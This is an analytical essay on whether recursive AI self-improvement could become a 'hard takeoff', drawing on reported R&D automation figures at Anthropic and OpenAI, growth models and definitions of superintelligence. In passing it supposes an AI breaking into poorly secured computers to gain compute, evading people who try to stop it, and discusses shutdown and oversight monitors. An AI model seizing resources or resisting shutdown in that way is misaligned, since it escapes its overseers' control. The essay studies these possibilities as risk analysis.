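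In August, Claude was at AL4 for 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. It was at AL3 or above for more than 90%, and did not reach AL5 in any area Anthropic measured. So people still directed Claude closely in nearly two thirds of the work. In the work at AL4, their role was more like the one Yudkowsky imagined for stage III, with a lot of high-level input and little programming.

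Much may have changed even if no work is at AL5. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for missing the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate AI research before fully automating it.

There are good reasons to treat the index with caution. Anthropic compiled it from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own Claude models to do the rating. If those models overrated work by other copies of Claude, the figure would be too high. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. The index also measures Claude's role in tasks. EconoTimes, still citing the August figure in mid-October, noted that the index does not compare Claude's performance with that of human researchers.

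The human share looks much smaller when measured by code. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Tom's Hardware reported that AI generated 75% of Google's new code by April and that engineers approved it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Anthropic's report a "bait and switch" because it showed people directing faster coding, not a system improving itself. He has a point about the code figures, because by this measure the human share is zero even when a person decides what to build and Claude writes all the code.

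People also no longer do most of the routine checking of agents' actions. Mint reports that in August Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time on its main internal platform. An automated monitor examined every action before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A separate system looked for problems afterwards and passed about 50 cases a week to people. Most individual steps don't require human approval, though people still supervise the tasks they belong to.

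In September OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern". Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, so agents accounted for about three quarters of the total hours. An agent may achieve much more or much less in an hour than a person does.

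Over the preceding six months, more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention. This excludes failed tasks, and an intervention could be anything from a brief hint to a change of plan. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. OpenAI adds that people still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system. It expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks, which is consistent with the arithmetic above.

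None of this shows whether either company has passed Bostrom's crossover. Tom's Hardware noted that Anthropic's report did not break down how much recent progress came from AI improving AI, as opposed to more computing power, more data and human-led research. METR later examined Anthropic's internal data. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found in November that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI's work on AI research.

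As a rough calculation, if progress has doubled and AI accounts for between half and all of the increase, then AI accounts for between a quarter and a half of present progress. That would put Anthropic short of the crossover. But METR's range for the speed-up is about 1.3 to 3 times, and at the upper end AI could account for two thirds of progress. The calculation also leaves out what AI was contributing before the speed-up, so Anthropic could already have passed the crossover.

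An experiment Anthropic published in April gives somewhat better evidence of what would happen if the people left. Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The experiment measured how much of the gap they could close between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. The agents could work within the project without people, but it is not clear that they could have picked a problem worth solving or noticed that the solution didn't transfer cleanly.

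Anthropic has also tested whether Claude could take over some of the choices that researchers make. It collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the person had chosen better. It preferred the best model's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The improvement is evidence that models are getting better at such choices, but Anthropic had picked moments when the human choice was poor, and beating those choices is much easier than replacing the researcher.

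METR's November report gives the most direct answer so far. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the report concluded AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Anthropic redacted much of the report, so outsiders cannot easily check this. If the conclusion is right, progress at Anthropic would slow greatly without its researchers, and human input there is still significant by the test that best fits the 2001 definition.

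OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes it as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input or supervision.

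## When self-improvement sustains itself and when it stalls

An AI that needs no help from people can still run out of ways to improve itself. The 2001 definition therefore also requires that self-improvement "does not halt" until the AI is well past human intelligence. Whether it halts depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next. One simple model treats self-improvement as a chain reaction, and another treats it as research that keeps getting harder. The two models predict different outcomes when that contribution is small.

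### A chain reaction

Suppose each improvement an AI makes to itself leads, on average, to *k* further improvements. If *k* is 0.9, a hundred improvements lead to 90 more, which lead to 81, and so on. Starting from a single improvement, the process produces an average total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 improvements, including the first, and then ends. The total is always finite when *k* is below 1, but it can be large, such as 100 when *k* is 0.99.

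If *k* is above 1, the process on average never ends, but it may grow slowly. When *k* is 1.0006, each generation contains 0.06% more improvements than the last, and that number doubles after about 1,155 generations. Doubling takes more than three years if a generation lasts a day, or about 19 hours if it lasts a minute.

In 2008 Yudkowsky compared a self-improving AI to a pile of uranium. Neutrons follow the same rules in a small pile as in a large one, but in a large pile each neutron is more likely to split another atom before it escapes. Adding uranium can therefore make the reaction sustain itself. He thought extra computing power might do the same for an AI that was already improving slowly.

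In the chain-reaction model, only a new improvement can lead to another, so the process ends once a generation produces none. The model is probably too pessimistic about an AI, which can try a different idea when its last one fails.

### Research that keeps getting harder

Economists who study innovation usually assume that researchers carry on whether or not their last idea worked, but that each advance takes more effort than the one before. To apply this to AI, we can define the level of an AI's software as the amount of research it can do on a fixed set of computers. Suppose this level is proportional to the total research effort so far raised to a power *r*. Doubling the total effort then multiplies the level by 1.6 if *r* is 0.7, by 2 if *r* is 1, and by 2.3 if *r* is 1.2.

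Now suppose the AI does all the research itself. To double its level, it has to multiply the total effort by 2^(1/*r*). Each time its level doubles, it works twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) / 2, or 2^((1−*r*)/*r*), times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes six months, the later ones take the following times.

| *r* | Length of the first four doublings, in months | Time to improve about a thousandfold |
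|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6, 8.1, 10.9, 14.6 | 27 years |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 6, 5.3, 4.8, 4.2 | Just over 3 years |

When *r* is 0.7, the AI improves more and more slowly but never stops, so it eventually reaches any given level. The 2001 definition requires only that improvement continue, not that it speed up. An AI that kept improving with an *r* of 0.7 until it was far above human intelligence would therefore meet this condition.

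The difference can stop mattering in practice, because the twentieth doubling would take about 141 years. In 2008, Yudkowsky was willing to call an AI flatlined if it needed fifty years to carry out the improvements it had already planned. But by its twentieth doubling, this AI would be at about a million times its starting level, and it might have passed human intelligence long before.

When *r* is above 1, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit in a finite time. For an *r* of 1.2, the level would become infinite after 55 months, though nobody expects that to happen. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that the level can become infinite in a finite time only if the time per feedback loop shrinks towards zero. If training a new model always takes at least a week, progress could still accelerate indefinitely, but the level would never become infinite.

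The research model also represents improvement only as more labour. An AI at twice the level does twice as much research of the same kind, as if there were two copies of it. The paper treats this as something of a lower bound, since an AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. However, two researchers working at once usually achieve less than twice as much as one, because they duplicate some of each other's work. Strong duplication would reduce the benefit of many copies.

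### Ceilings

Neither model includes an upper limit. Suppose an AI has to reach 16 times its starting level to match a person, but the best possible software for its computers would reach only 8 times that level. The AI would reach the limit in about 16 months if *r* were 1.2, and in about 25 months if *r* were 0.7, though in practice it would probably slow down as it approached the limit. Neither case would be a hard takeoff, even though the AI with *r* = 1.2 would accelerate for most of the way. If the limit were 1,000 times the starting level, both AIs would go far beyond the human level.

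Self-improvement can also stall because of a limit on one part of the system. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes "growth spurts" that end this way. Code that already achieves half of a chip's maximum efficiency can become at most twice as efficient. Or suppose training a model involves two steps that cost the same, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI makes that step free, training costs half as much as before, and the gains stop until AI learns to improve the other step. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in running models more efficiently, and less in designing new architectures.

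More hardware can raise the limit on self-improvement. If better AI earns more money, and the money buys more chips, improvement may continue after research on software alone would have nearly stopped. But the process then depends on chipmakers and on the people who allow data centres to be built. According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, local opposition ended at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

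### Yudkowsky and Hanson

Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated self-improving AI in late 2008 on a blog they both wrote for. They disagreed mainly about whether one AI could get far ahead of everyone else by improving itself.

Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to reinvesting the interest on a bond. Spending the interest leaves you with the same income every year, while using it to buy more bonds makes your wealth grow exponentially. Human brains have hardly changed in historical times, yet human knowledge has grown roughly exponentially or faster. An AI that rewrote its own methods of thinking would improve its brain as well as its knowledge. Computer power grew exponentially while people designed the chips, and Yudkowsky thought it would be very odd if it stayed on the same curve once the improving computers did the research.

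He expected self-improvement either to peter out quickly or to "go FOOM", after the sound of an explosion. Steady progress on a human timescale would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he considered unlikely. He granted that physics sets limits, but saw no reason for the easy gains to run out just before the human level.

An AI that was improving slowly might speed up by renting many more computers or breaking into poorly secured ones. Even if 10,000 times as much computing power made it only ten times as effective, that would be a big gain, and every later improvement would benefit from the extra hardware. Yudkowsky also expected a jump when an AI understood the theory of AI well enough to rewrite a standard textbook on it, which is a much greater achievement than editing its own source code.

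The weakest part of this case is the claim that gradual progress requires exactly the right rate of self-improvement. If the first doubling takes six months, values of *r* as different as 0.7 and 1.2 both give years of progress at a pace people could follow. The two curves eventually diverge, as Yudkowsky expected, but by then the AI may have passed human intelligence or reached a ceiling. He also believed that no mathematics could predict the course of a hard takeoff in numbers. If so, it is hard to see how he could be confident that the range of rates between a stall and a hard takeoff is narrow.

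Yudkowsky later put the question in a form that researchers can investigate. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) identified the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much thinking ability a system gains by using its existing ability to get more. Estimates of *r* are attempts to measure these returns.

Hanson replied that improvements come from many sources and spread. He had opened the debate with UberTool, an imaginary company that uses its own tools to make better tools. He compared it with the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who hoped that better tools for thinking would help his team build still better ones. But Engelbart's ideas, including the computer mouse, spread, and other people made most of the later advances.

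In the chain-reaction model, suppose each improvement leads to 1.1 others, 0.5 inside the AI that made it and 0.6 elsewhere. Improvement in the economy as a whole sustains itself, but the AI would soon stall if it cut itself off. To keep improving, it would have to keep trading ideas with everyone else, and they would keep up with it.

Yudkowsky doubted that a crowd could substitute for one larger mind. He argued that four chimpanzees do not add up to a human, and that a thousand scientists who have split a field's papers among themselves cannot connect the ideas in them as well as one scientist who has read them all. This is a fair point about groups of people, who communicate slowly, through words. It doesn't show that a single AI could find most useful ideas by itself.

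METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Anthropic removed it, saying it wanted to avoid accelerating other AI developers. Anthropic evidently believes its methods would spread if they became public, which gives Hanson some support. But it also believes it can keep them from spreading for a while, which helps Yudkowsky's side.

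### Estimating the strength of the loop

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion, which he thought would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues, most of them economists, reply that it might not if ideas become harder to find or some other input runs short. They ask when AI could achieve "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and computing power.

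This condition differs from a hard takeoff in two ways. It requires progress to accelerate, whereas the 2001 definition of a hard takeoff only requires progress to continue. It also holds the number of human researchers fixed rather than removing them, so people can remain essential. A laboratory could therefore have self-sustaining acceleration without a hard takeoff, or the reverse.

Cunningham and colleagues find that acceleration sustains itself when the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

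- the return to research, which corresponds to *r*
- how much effective research effort increases when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms become more efficient

In the research model above, AI does all the work, and the amount it does is proportional to its level. The last two quantities therefore multiply to 1, and the condition is that *r* is greater than 1. Today people still do part of the work, so all three quantities matter.

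They estimate the return to research, *r*, by comparing two growth rates. The efficiency of AI algorithms has roughly tripled each year, so developers need about a third as much computing power as the year before to train a model of the same ability. Research staff and computing power for experiments have also roughly tripled each year. The ratio of these growth rates, ln 3 / ln 3, gives an *r* of 1, which is on the boundary.

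Cunningham and colleagues measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Past models gained about 6.5 points each time computing power increased by a factor of 2.7, and they assume that more efficient algorithms have the same effect. Acceleration would then sustain itself if each additional point raised research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

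The best available estimate is lower, at about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Anthropic's staff reported that using Claude made them about four times as productive. Reaching 15% per point would take a roughly ninefold gain over the same 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that acceleration was probably not yet sustaining itself, though they think the return per point has been rising and do not rule out that this could change soon.

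This conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. The fourfold gain is self-reported and very likely too high. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% per point. But *r* could be well above 1. The studies that Cunningham and colleagues cite estimate algorithmic progress at from 2.5 times a year, for the first phase of training a large model, to 10 times a year, for the whole process. If research inputs tripled each year, these figures give an *r* between 0.8 and 2.1. With an *r* of 2.1, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, which a true fourfold gain would pass.

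OpenAI, however, reported in July that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. If inputs are growing much faster than they used to, and progress has not sped up as much, then *r* is lower than the historical figures suggest.

Studies of software's history, including one by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought, indicate that better algorithms alone do not make the next ones easy enough to find for progress to accelerate. Acceleration would require the additional research AI can do as it improves.

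### The sceptics and the alarm

Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer, is more doubtful. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. On Cunningham and colleagues' central figures, it would have to be only about 1.8 times stronger. But with the range from METR's survey in place of the fourfold productivity gain, it would have to be 3.5 to 7 times stronger. Much of the apparent disagreement could therefore stem from different estimates of how much AI helps researchers.

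Naam also points to OpenAI's records of its own research. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human intervention 86% of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, they reached 80% success on tasks of about 15 minutes, and they did no better in July than over the whole period. But on METR's coding tests, Claude Mythos Preview reached 80% on tasks that take a person three hours. Naam concludes that real research is at least ten times harder than such tests suggest.

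The tasks differ, as he acknowledges, and an intervention does not prove that the agent would have failed without it. These figures are better evidence that AI research still depends on people than evidence that its returns are low, because an AI that needs help every 15 minutes could still contribute a great deal to the next model.

*Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* reports that two other sceptics, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, find that each unit of AI progress has taken more resources than the last, and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. In the research model, too, each doubling takes more effort than the one before, whatever the value of *r*. When *r* is 1.2, for example, it takes about 1.8 times as much effort, but the AI works twice as fast, so progress still accelerates. The rise in effort therefore has to be compared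 with the rise in what AI can do.

The same article quotes an opposing view from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks AI research resembles mathematics. AI recently went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems, and he expects a similar leap in research, where extreme persistence should also turn up many easy gains. This seems most plausible for work that a computer can check quickly, because repeated attempts use a lot of compute when each idea needs a large training run to test it.

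In September 2026 more than twenty researchers published the paper "What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?" They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jack Clark of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI. An Israeli press account, Srugim's *'מיליוני חוקרים דיגיטליים'* ("Millions of digital researchers"), summarises their argument that once AI is expert at AI research, a single organisation might run the equivalent of millions of leading human researchers. Progress could then outpace governments' ability to understand and respond to it, and the opportunity to act might close soon after the explosion began. The researchers want governments to prepare before that happens.

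The paper warns of a possible explosion, and it matters that people who run AI research signed it. But millions of digital researchers would not guarantee an explosion, because they would also need computing power for their experiments and would duplicate some of each other's work. How much they achieved would depend on *r*.

### Whether AI has doubled the pace

Anthropic uses a simpler test, whether AI has doubled the pace of progress. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company's public risk report of August 2026 put the speed-up below twofold, but the private version was less definite. The private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR, which saw the private version, calculated that one of the indicators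 implied a factor of 1.97.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Thezvi, read the later evidence as showing that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

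That later evidence comes from the eleven weeks METR spent inside Anthropic. METR compared how quickly the company's models gained points on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index before and after October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

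If so, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast, and other changes account for the rest of the speedup. The pace of progress at Anthropic may therefore have doubled without AI alone doubling it, which would make the company's August statement roughly correct.

The estimate also depends on the choice of models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have scored below their actual ability, or the company may tune its models to such tests less than its competitors do. Infobae adds that METR thought the index might exaggerate real gains because it measures tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow.

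Naam argued in September that progress showed no sign of accelerating. Thezvi thinks one could still say this of publicly released models, apart from a jump at Mythos, but not once METR's data on unreleased models is included. The estimated speed-up was at least 1.5 when Anthropic released Opus 5.5, 1.7 when it released Haiku 5.5, and 1.9 in METR's report. METR's figure was higher than the Haiku 5.5 figure partly because it included newer models, so the increase may be less rapid than it looks.

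Even a lasting twofold speed-up would not show that improvement can sustain itself. Suppose people supply a steady stream of improvements, and *k* is 0.5. Each human improvement leads to half an AI improvement, then a quarter, and so on, for a total of two including the original. Progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI, but it dies away if people stop contributing. If *k* were 0.9, a laboratory would progress ten times as fast and still be below the point at which improvement sustains itself.

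Knowing how much each new model adds would be more informative. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model felt about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If the newer model scores five points higher on the Epoch index, that doubling works out to 15% per point. If the true gap is smaller, the latest step would pass Cunningham and colleagues' threshold, even though the average since early 2025 does not.

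METR gave these reports very little weight because staff answered informal polls without much thought, and because a person who works faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. For example, writing code faster doesn't shorten the wait for experiments. So the polls don't show whether the loop has become strong enough to sustain itself.

METR also looked for anything that might soon halt progress, and found no evidence of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. But its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it has no confidence in this conclusion.

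## When human intelligence counts as clearly exceeded

An AI's self-improvement counts as a hard takeoff only if it takes the AI well beyond human intelligence, even if the self-improvement never stalls. Yudkowsky didn't say whose intelligence he meant, which abilities count or how big the "significant margin" must be.

### Which humans

*The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) describes human intelligence as a probability distribution and criticizes predictions of runaway growth for not specifying which point on it a machine has to exceed. That point could be the average person or the smartest human ever.

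Bostrom dealt with this by naming several levels. His human baseline is the intellectual ability of a representative adult with the information sources and technology available in developed countries in 2014. A single AI reaches the civilisation baseline when it is as capable as all of humanity, as *Superintelligence 6* explains. Strong superintelligence is far above that. Bostrom also defined plain "superintelligence", according to *Superintelligence Reading Group*, as an intellect that thinks far better than people do "in virtually all domains of interest".

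The human baseline seems too low for the end of a hard takeoff, since an AI could be far above the average adult and still be a worse engineer than its own programmers. The civilisation baseline seems too high. If an AI surpassed everyone who ever lived and then stopped improving, it would be odd to deny that it had transcended human intelligence just because eight billion people working together could still beat it. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) nevertheless use this baseline when they describe an intelligence explosion as ending in systems that far surpass "biological humanity as a whole".

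The best expert in each field is a reasonable standard between the two. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts AI progress, uses this standard for its two most general milestones. Its other three milestones concern only AI research.

| Milestone | Definition | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Can replace an AI company's entire coding staff | Without human coders, and using 5% of the company's computing power, it keeps the work going as fast as human coders would without AI |
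| Superhuman AI Researcher | Can do all AI research, making human researchers obsolete | It also chooses and interprets experiments as well as a staff who are all as skilled as the best researcher, using 1% of the computing power |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Its lead over the company's best researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the median one | Same limits on computing power |
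| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States |
| Artificial Superintelligence (ASI) | Its lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks | It could automate the same jobs at that higher level |

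In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) restated the first milestone as the point where a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. The company might still employ the engineers, since they could be useful even if they were worth less than the AI.

Despite its name, a TED-AI only has to match the best experts. An ASI has to exceed them by a margin, which the AI Futures Project measures in standard deviations. Suppose the best person in a field is three standard deviations above the median, a level that about one trained person in 740 would reach. An ASI would have to be six standard deviations above that person, or nine above the median. If ability followed a normal curve that far up, about one person in nine billion billion would be as good. This measures how rare such a person would be, not how much more they could achieve. It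 also cannot apply to every task, since many people already play tic-tac-toe perfectly and no AI will ever play it better.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets a higher standard. It defines a superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and that takes perhaps a tenth of the time. The definition fixes the date because human ability rises as tools improve. Without a fixed date, people could match any AI by building a superintelligence and asking it for the answer.

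Software that beats the best individual may be close to beating a large organisation, because people can copy it. A TED-AI must be able to do any tenth of those remote jobs using half of America's AI computing power, so it amounts to an enormous workforce of top experts. It would probably outperform most human organisations unless its copies worked together badly.

### Uneven ability

Mathematics is a good test of whether AI has clearly exceeded human intelligence, because AI has advanced so far in it. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that an unreleased model had proved that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can become infinite in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. On 6 October, in "Sharing AI progress in mathematics", it published 722 manuscripts by the same model, more work than any mathematician could produce at once. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that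 lets a computer check each step, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

But people still often intervene when OpenAI's agents do research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If the mathematics model is no better at such work than those agents, whether it has passed the human level depends on how one combines its strengths and weaknesses.

AI plainly hasn't exceeded human intelligence under the strictest rule. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) calls a machine superintelligent only if it far surpasses every human in every intellectual domain. That rule seems too strict, since an AI that outperformed every human at everything except writing sonnets would fail.

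Defining intelligence as average performance across all possible problems gives the opposite result. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) argues that by this definition AI may already be smarter than any human, because a person can learn only a few subjects while a computer can run any algorithm a person uses. The paper also treats general AI and superintelligence as the same thing and concludes that takeoff is hard by definition. This makes "hard takeoff" nearly useless as a term, because it would apply to an AI that never improved itself.

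*Organizing Intelligence* (2026), which models firms that employ both people and machines, compares AI with every possible mixture of human workers. Suppose the best mathematician scores 10 for mathematics and 3 for management, and the best manager scores 2 and 10. A firm that employs equal numbers of each averages 6 and 6.5. The "convex hull" is the set of all averages that human staff can reach. An AI inside this set is a "minimal" general intelligence, and one that dominates the whole set is superintelligent. An AI that scores 30 for mathematics and 1 for management is neither, because it is better than every human firm at mathematics but worse than every one at management.

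*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to find such weaknesses. It divides cognition into ten faculties, including memory, learning, reasoning and social cognition, and would compare an AI's score on each with those of a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. An AI below the median on even one faculty would probably struggle with some real-world tasks. An AI in the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample, but the sample might not include the world's best experts. The method is therefore better for showing that an AI falls short than for showing that it is far ahead. Good tests are also scarce for learning, attention, social cognition and metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own thinking).

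*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects human baselines as a guide to progress and proposes measuring how quickly an AI adapts to new tasks. Adaptation speed matters for a self-improving AI because a weakness it can fix by itself in a week is much less of an obstacle than one only people can fix. If the mathematics model could quickly learn to run a research project, it would be closer to the end of a hard takeoff than its current scores suggest.

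An AI that regularly needs help with a day's research has not exceeded "human intelligence", which most naturally means general ability when no field is specified. Bostrom's "virtually all domains" seems about right, since it allows a few harmless gaps but not one this large. An AI with uneven abilities could still be dangerous. A reader who commented on *Superintelligence 6* pointed out that, to be dangerous, an AI might need to excel only at something like warfare or financial trading, and at outwitting people who tried to stop it.

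### Why the margin matters

The margin excludes an AI that reaches human level and stays there, as on Yudkowsky's slow path. Such an AI could transform the economy, but its makers could still follow its reasoning and check its work.

Yudkowsky, quoted in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), thought it unlikely that AI would cross the vast gap from amoeba to village idiot and then stop at human genius. On this view, the whole human range is a small part of a very long scale. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* also argues that human intelligence is nothing special, but concludes that passing it need not set off rapid growth. The two conclusions are compatible, since an AI could continue past the human level without improving any faster.

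An AI might stop near the human level because it learned mostly from human work. This applies much less to systems that learn by playing against themselves or searching for solutions in simulation. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* notes that such systems can surpass people without imitating them.

Because AI's abilities are uneven, it is also less likely to stay at the human level for long. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AI that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks to already be superhuman at many of them. By the time its weakest important skill reaches the human level, it may be far ahead of people in the others.

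A lead over human experts can be statistically significant without being large. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) requires a superintelligent agent to beat groups of experts in every type of task by a statistically significant margin, for example two standard errors. An agent that scored 80.2% against the experts' 80.0% would pass this test if enough trials had cut the standard error of the gap to 0.1 points. Such a small lead would hardly count as transcending human intelligence. The scale has other requirements, including continued self-improvement, but its margin test should also set a minimum lead.

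### A start that depends on the ending

Even if everyone agrees on the human level and the margin, the definition has a logical problem. A hard takeoff must continue until it passes the human level by that margin, so whether one is under way depends on what happens later. Suppose two companies start identical copies of an AI on 1 May, and for a month the copies improve at the same rate without help. In June, one finds a better way to learn and goes on to far exceed human intelligence, while the other tries a series of bad ideas and stalls below the human level. Only the first was in a hard takeoff in May, though nobody could have found any difference between them at the time.

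The sentence "he began his fatal illness on Monday" works in the same way. Suppose he and his neighbour catch the same infection on Monday, and he dies but the neighbour recovers. Only he began a fatal illness that day. His death doesn't change what happened on Monday, but it determines whether this description of Monday is true. The 2001 definition is therefore not contradictory, though it is awkward to apply in May.

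One reply is to treat the condition as a claim about what the AI is capable of at the time. A hard takeoff would then begin once an AI was able to climb well past human intelligence without significant help, whether or not it eventually did. In the same way, a rocket that has reached escape velocity can leave the Earth without further thrust, even if it hits a satellite a minute later. This reading fits Yudkowsky's phrase "does not require" human input, which concerns what the climb needs. But "does not halt" describes what actually happens, so it has to become "would not halt if left alone".

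This allows a takeoff to have a definite start, but a forecaster cannot observe that start. Nor can the forecaster calculate it the way engineers calculate escape velocity, because there is no agreed theory of how far an AI can improve itself. The forecaster also has to decide how likely success must be before an AI counts as capable of it, since the two copies had the same capacity in May and only luck separated them in June.

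On this reading, a power cut or deliberate shutdown interrupts a hard takeoff that had already begun. If the AI stalls because it has run out of ideas, it never had the capacity, so no takeoff began. The same should apply if it stalls for lack of extra chips and could not have gone much further on its existing supplies.

Another reply keeps the definition as it is and assigns a probability. In May the forecaster might give each copy a 40% chance of being in a hard takeoff. This expresses the uncertainty, but it means little unless the forecaster also specifies the human level, the margin and a deadline. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a much older survey that asked experts how soon after human-level AI machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median answers were a 10% chance within two years and 75% within thirty. People might do much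 of the work of getting from one level to the other, so these are not probabilities of a hard takeoff.

Forecasts from a detailed model also depend heavily on judgement. The AI Futures Project's simulations range from ones that reach ASI within months of a Superhuman AI Researcher to ones where the intelligence explosion stalls until more computing power arrives. Using settings from Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, the model gave a 43% chance of getting from an Automated Coder to ASI within three years. Lifland raised this to 60%, mainly because the model omits the automation of chipmaking and the wider economy.

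Forecasters should publish both the chance that an AI passes the line if left alone and the chance that it actually passes, since someone might shut it down first. Suppose the first chance is 40%, and there is an independent 25% chance of a shutdown before the AI passes the line. The chance that it actually passes is then 0.4 × 0.75, or 30%. After a shutdown, the 30% forecast can be scored, because the AI did not pass the line, but nobody can check the 40%. If people shut the AI down because of the forecast, a good warning may also look like a false alarm. Forecasters should therefore present the 40% as the warning.

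People could also use the term only in retrospect, much as economists often date the start of a recession after it is well under way. This follows the 2001 wording most closely and avoids guesswork, but forecasters couldn't use it to say whether a takeoff is happening now. Anyone who has to act sooner needs an observable warning sign.

In retrospect, an AI that people shut down for good a day before it passed human intelligence was never in a hard takeoff, just as a man's dangerous illness was not fatal if he died in a car crash. So nobody could stop a hard takeoff before that point. Safety researchers would find this very inconvenient, since they want to be able to say what a shutdown prevented.

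If a power cut stops the AI for an hour and it then carries on where it left off, it seems pedantic to call this a halt in the climb, and a historian could reasonably say the takeoff began before the cut. But if engineers had to redesign the AI to get it going again, they supplied significant new input, so any hard takeoff could only have begun after the repair.

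## Why a self-sustaining takeoff need not be a fast one

Yudkowsky's August definition of a hard takeoff has no time limit, so a takeoff of any length could meet it. Most other definitions are based on duration, including one he had published two months earlier.

### Yudkowsky's other definition

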